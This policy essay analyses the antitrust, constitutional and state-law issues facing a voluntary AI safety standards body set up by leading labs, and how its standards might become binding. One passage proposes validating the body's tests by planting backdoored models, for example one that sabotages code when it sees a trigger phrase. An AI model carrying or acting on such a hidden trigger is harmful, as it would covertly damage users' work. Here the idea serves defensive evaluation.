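Hydrolevel, a small company, made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its main competitor was vice-chair of the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He helped draft an inquiry to the society, and the committee's chairman replied in terms that made Hydrolevel's device look unsafe. The competitor's salespeople showed the reply to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. A Google engineer on loan to SAFA could do similar damage to a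 startup by sending a single email. SAFA could avoid most of this risk by letting only its permanent staff interpret the rules.

Packing a standards vote with new members is also legally risky. Many state and local governments adopt the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. When the association was about to approve plastic conduit, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that they were only trying to influence the governments that adopt the code. Companies have almost complete antitrust immunity when they lobby a legislature for a self-serving law, but in *Allied Tube* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to extend that immunity to what the steel companies did at the association's meeting. SAFA's founders hope that lawmakers will adopt its standards, so they should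 expect courts to look closely at how those standards passed.

### A common release rule

If members agree not to release a model until outside testers have finished, the agreement limits what each lab can sell and when. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the founders could argue that buyers can't check a model themselves and that testing makes the product better.

SAFA's founders would have to be careful with arguments about safety. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that bidding on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because it rested on the claim that competition itself was harmful, and Congress had already decided otherwise. The founders can therefore say that testing gives customers better models, but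 they can't safely say that they agreed to race less because racing is dangerous, even though many people want a body like SAFA for that reason.

A release rule should also set only a minimum. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers over a joint programme on pollution controls, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing the equipment. The companies settled without a trial. SAFA could protect itself by stating in its charter that any member may test for longer or adopt stronger safeguards without asking the others.

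### Shutting out a non-member

The founders take a larger risk if they punish labs that stay outside. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of dress designers and manufacturers, refused to supply shops that also sold copies of its members' designs. It sent people to inspect shops, ran tribunals to decide which dresses were copies, and fined members who broke the boycott. The Guild had a good reason to dislike copies, but the Supreme Court still ruled against it in 1941, calling it "in reality an extra-governmental agency". SAFA could look rather similar if it used its inspectors, panel and forfeitable bonds to make suppliers or customers boycott outsiders.

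Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, relied on private telephone lines to members of the New York Stock Exchange. In 1959 the Exchange told its members to disconnect him and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that this would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. The Exchange's legal duty to police its members might have excused the boycott, but not when the Exchange had given Silver no reasons and no chance to answer. SAFA has no such duty, so its excuse would be weaker than the Exchange's.

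Courts have since become more tolerant of expulsion. In 1985 the Supreme Court decided that a buying cooperative for office-supply shops could expel a member without a hearing, unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. Expelling a lab from SAFA is legally fairly safe today because the lab loses almost nothing by it, but once membership becomes valuable enough to make labs obey, an expelled lab will have a much stronger case.

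Google could decide on its own that its cloud would not host models without a SAFA certificate. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made that decision together, they would be agreeing to deny a competitor something it needs, and a good safety reason might not protect them under competition law.

### An agreed slowdown

An agreement to develop models more slowly would carry the most antitrust risk, because it directly limits what competitors produce. Most of the benefit would go to the public, which is hard to count in the agreement's favour under *Professional Engineers*. The government's enforcers may also be unsympathetic. In August, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that competition among model developers looked healthy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He cited their almost weekly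 releases as evidence, and a slowdown would make those releases less frequent.

The White House told the labs to agree on standards among themselves, but encouragement from officials is not a defence under competition law. Oil companies made much the same argument in the 1930s, after officials had supported their plan to buy up surplus petrol. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled that officials who "winked at" the plan could not make it legal, since only Congress had that power.

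The law treats a slowdown that one company chooses alone very differently from one agreed with rivals. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve later models. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January. Neither step needs anyone's permission, and OpenAI could independently copy both. A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same is riskier, because a rival might accept the offer simply by slowing down.

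### What protection the labs could get

Congress has given standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits since 2004. If a body notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting work on its standards, courts judge that work under the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs recover only their actual losses. If a mistaken standard cost a startup $100 million, SAFA would owe $100 million instead of $300 million. To qualify, a body has to let interested parties take part, balance their interests, work by consensus and hear appeals. A SAFA that only its founders could influence would struggle to meet these conditions. The limit on damages protects only the body, so Google could still owe triple damages.

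The founders could also describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Neither prevents a private lawsuit, and officials can later change their minds, but a favourable letter would discourage some plaintiffs and show the founders where the limits are.

Antitrust experts mostly seem to favour this modest approach. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected their views on whether an agreed slowdown should get special protection. Hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption, and many thought existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation, preferably with guidance such as prompt review letters. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise argues that labs already have more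 room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

The labs asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC Chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and permission to limit development jointly (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

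These suspicions are reasonable, but the two requests are consistent. A lab that sincerely wants all labs to slow down needs either a law that requires it or legal permission for the labs to agree to it, and it might ask for both because it expects to get neither. A better test of sincerity would be whether the labs accepted an exemption from competition law that covered only agreements a public official had approved and published.

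Narrower protection has more support. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bipartisan bill with antitrust protections for AI companies that share information about threats and work on standards. According to a supporter quoted by Senator Banks's office (2026), it covers cyberattacks, loss of control, foreign adversaries, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Narrow protection like this would cover much of what SAFA plans to do first, such as rules for reporting incidents, without letting members decide how fast the industry moves.

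SAFA also has to consider the European Union, where the Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue for an illegal agreement. European guidelines favor voluntary standards that anyone can help write, but the content of an agreement also matters. Around 2000 the Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because buyers would save on electricity and everyone would gain from less pollution. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A European court might therefore be more willing than an American one to credit the public benefits of a release rule, but it would also punish labs that treated the rule as a maximum.

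### How a private standard becomes binding

A law would remove most of these antitrust problems and also bind labs that refuse to join. Thomas points out that brokers can coordinate on standards through FINRA because Congress wrote the arrangement into law. The New York Stock Exchange, which had lost to Silver, won a 1975 case about fixed commissions because the SEC had the power to supervise them and was using it.

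A voluntary body could gain binding force in four main ways.

| Route | Who has to act | Whom it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statute recognises the body | Congress | Every lab the statute covers | Needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote |
| Regulators, states or courts adopt its standards | Officials or judges | Labs under their authority | Adopted tests can become outdated |
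| Government buys only from labs that meet the standards | Federal or state purchasers | Labs that want those contracts | Little hold over other labs |
| A lab needs a licence or a pass to sell a model | Congress, then an agency | Anyone selling in the country | Cannot recall copies people have downloaded |

Hospital accreditation in the United States shows how recognition can work. In 1951, medical associations founded a private accreditation body, now called the Joint Commission. When Congress created Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, in 1965, it treated accredited hospitals as meeting most of Medicare's conditions. Hospitals could decline accreditation, but then needed a government inspection to get Medicare's money. SAFA could gain power in the same way without every lab having to join.

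Adoption by regulators is easier, because federal law already encourages agencies to use private standards where practical. The difficulty is keeping up with revisions. If SAFA revised its tests every 90 days and an agency took 90 days to approve each revision, every test would become law just as its replacement appeared. An agency could avoid this by setting the required level of safety itself and letting SAFA update the test methods, while keeping the right to reject any change.

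Courts could apply SAFA's standards even to a lab that had never joined. After an accident, a judge or jury would ask whether the lab had taken reasonable care, and a widely used industry test would be good evidence of what was reasonable. But a lab could meet the standard and still lose. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, although few tugboat companies supplied them. The court reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

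### The opening in California's SB 53

California offers a route that does not require Congress to act. SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It puts the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and explain how it incorporates national, international and "industry-consensus" standards. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

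A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote SAFA's rules into their frameworks, California's attorney general could then enforce them. The fine would hardly matter to a leading lab, but few companies would want a public case over a broken safety promise.

The weakness is that a lab can rewrite its framework without the state's approval, though it has to publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A contract with SAFA could close this gap by requiring labs to keep the rules in their frameworks while they are members. Labs outside SAFA would have to explain how they use industry standards but would not have to adopt SAFA's.

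### How much public power a private body can hold

If Congress recognised SAFA, the Constitution would limit the powers Congress could give it. A 1935 law let the producers of two thirds of the nation's coal agree with representatives of a majority of miners on maximum working hours, and those limits then bound every other producer. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the law gave some companies power over their competitors. A law that let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write binding rules for Meta would have the same flaw.

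Congress tried again with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1940. FINRA relies on the same principle, which is why Thomas insists that an agency make the final decision on an AI body's rules.

Courts have more recently considered how meaningful the government's final say over a private regulator must be. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington considered FINRA's attempt to expel a small brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure. An expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it and would probably have destroyed the firm. The court let FINRA hold its hearing but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The ruling was preliminary and concerned only expulsion. If an AI oversight body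 issued an order that could put a lab out of business, the ruling suggests that a government agency should review the order before it takes effect. The agency would still need emergency powers for urgent dangers.

The Supreme Court was more permissive in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission lets a private company estimate the costs of a subsidy fund, and the estimates determine what telephone companies pay. Under the commission's rules, the estimates take effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the commission kept the final decision. The ruling supports Thomas's fast track for technical changes to a test.

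The law on enforcement is less settled. Appeals courts disagreed about a private authority that polices horse racing under the FTC's supervision. One court objected that the FTC could not change the authority's rules, and Congress quickly amended the law to allow this. The same court later accepted the rulemaking arrangement but objected that the authority could investigate and penalise people before the FTC had any say. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider the cases in light of *Consumers' Research*. Congress could reduce this uncertainty for an AI body by letting the supervising agency stop an investigation as well as overturn a penalty.

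A state that gave SAFA official powers would also have to supervise it. Practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board, which sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court decided in 2015 that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because no disinterested state official had supervised it.

### Deciding that the tests work

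Hassabis expects that formal requirements "could quickly follow" once SAFA's tests have been "shown to be effective and robust". Robustness and effectiveness require different evidence. A test is robust if another team gets the same result and a lab can't train a model to pass it without making the model safer. SAFA could probably find out within a year whether its tests meet that standard. A test is effective if it keeps dangerous models off the market, but disasters are too rare to show this directly.

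SAFA could instead ask outsiders to build models with hidden faults, such as one that sabotages code whenever it sees a certain phrase, and mix them with ordinary models. Suppose testers caught all 20 faulty models. Testers who miss 14 percent of such faults would have only about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so this result would be good evidence that they miss fewer than 14 percent. Equally good evidence that they miss fewer than 5 percent would require catching 59 in a row. Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so even these results would probably overstate how well the tests detect accidental faults.

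Someone outside SAFA also has to check its work. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office examined 500 hospitals that both the Joint Commission and state inspectors had visited. The state inspectors had found serious problems at 157, and the Commission had missed serious problems at 123 of those. CAISI could run a similar check by retesting a random sample of the models SAFA had passed. Congress would learn far more from the results than from SAFA's own report on its success.

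Founders are poor judges of when the legal duty should begin, because delaying it can be worth a lot of money to them. Suppose a lab has revenue of $65 billion a year, and each new model increases that by 10 percent. A 30-day wait before each release would cost it about $540 million in sales, or roughly $2.2 billion a year if it released four models. While the tests were voluntary, the lab could shorten the wait whenever it liked. But a founder that was losing customers to a lab outside SAFA might want the law sooner. In both cases, the founder would prefer the duty to begin when its own models could pass easily, and by then the test may no longer be useful.

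SAFA's staff have the opposite bias, since a legal requirement would make their organisation more powerful. A public official should therefore decide whether the tests become compulsory, using criteria set in advance. Congress could pass a law now that makes the tests compulsory on a fixed date unless the Commerce Secretary finds that they do not work and publicly explains why. Founders who wanted more time would then have to argue that their own tests do not work. An inattentive Secretary could let a useless test become compulsory, so the independent retesting would have to come first.

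### Preparing for a law or replacing it

The stalled White House order is weak evidence that voluntary bodies displace law. The order had already run into opposition when the founders decided to go ahead without government oversight, so SAFA can't have caused its failure. The danger arose later, after the White House told the labs to agree among themselves first, because every new pledge then gave officials another reason to wait. Governments elsewhere have also settled for pledges. On 9 November six countries and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which sets no common risk limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that Google and Meta did not sign.

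But these promises have not so far stopped Congress from considering stronger measures. The three frontier AI bills were still before it in December, and a spokesperson for Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has called AI a top priority for the party's new majority, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

California's SB 53 is the best evidence that voluntary practice can lead to binding law. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, and other labs soon wrote their own. SB 53 then made publishing a framework compulsory and breaking it punishable, and it has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and the government gets the power to check their claims. They expect evidence from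 SB 53 to inform later policy, but say the law should not be the last word on how the United States governs AI.

The same history suggests that existing voluntary practice makes it easy for lawmakers to require little more. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and let the state sue over models that posed an imminent threat. The governor vetoed it, and the law that followed a year later was much closer to what the leading labs already did. The veto had several causes, so these events don't prove that the voluntary frameworks weakened the law.

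Amodei's latest proposal would go well beyond existing practice. On 30 November he published five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use, under a procedure designed to prevent arbitrary decisions.
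- Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit would restrict how soon a much more capable model could help build its successors.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advanced across the industry.

The government would impose the last two, so the labs would not need to agree on a pace, and most of the antitrust risk would disappear. Amodei also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single defecting company could put the public at risk. He notes that after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, the White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

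But Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for a statute (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). Anthropic has a fair excuse, since a lab that waited three months alone could fall badly behind. If Congress simply copied what the most careful lab was doing, though, the legal wait would be less than a quarter of what Amodei, that lab's chief executive, proposes.

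SAFA may therefore influence what a law requires more than whether one passes. Its founders could limit the damage by publishing two versions of each important rule, one they will follow now and a stricter one they would accept if it bound everybody. They would not be agreeing to follow the stricter version, so it would carry much less antitrust risk, and lawmakers would not mistake the weaker version for the most that labs could bear.

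The new Congress will offer some evidence of how the founders use that influence. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation Congress passed. As long as a veto seems likely, a founder can support a strict bill with little fear of having to obey it, so public support will reveal little. Lobbying against the bill's blocking power or its rules on internal use would reveal much more, particularly if the founder argued that SAFA made those provisions unnecessary.
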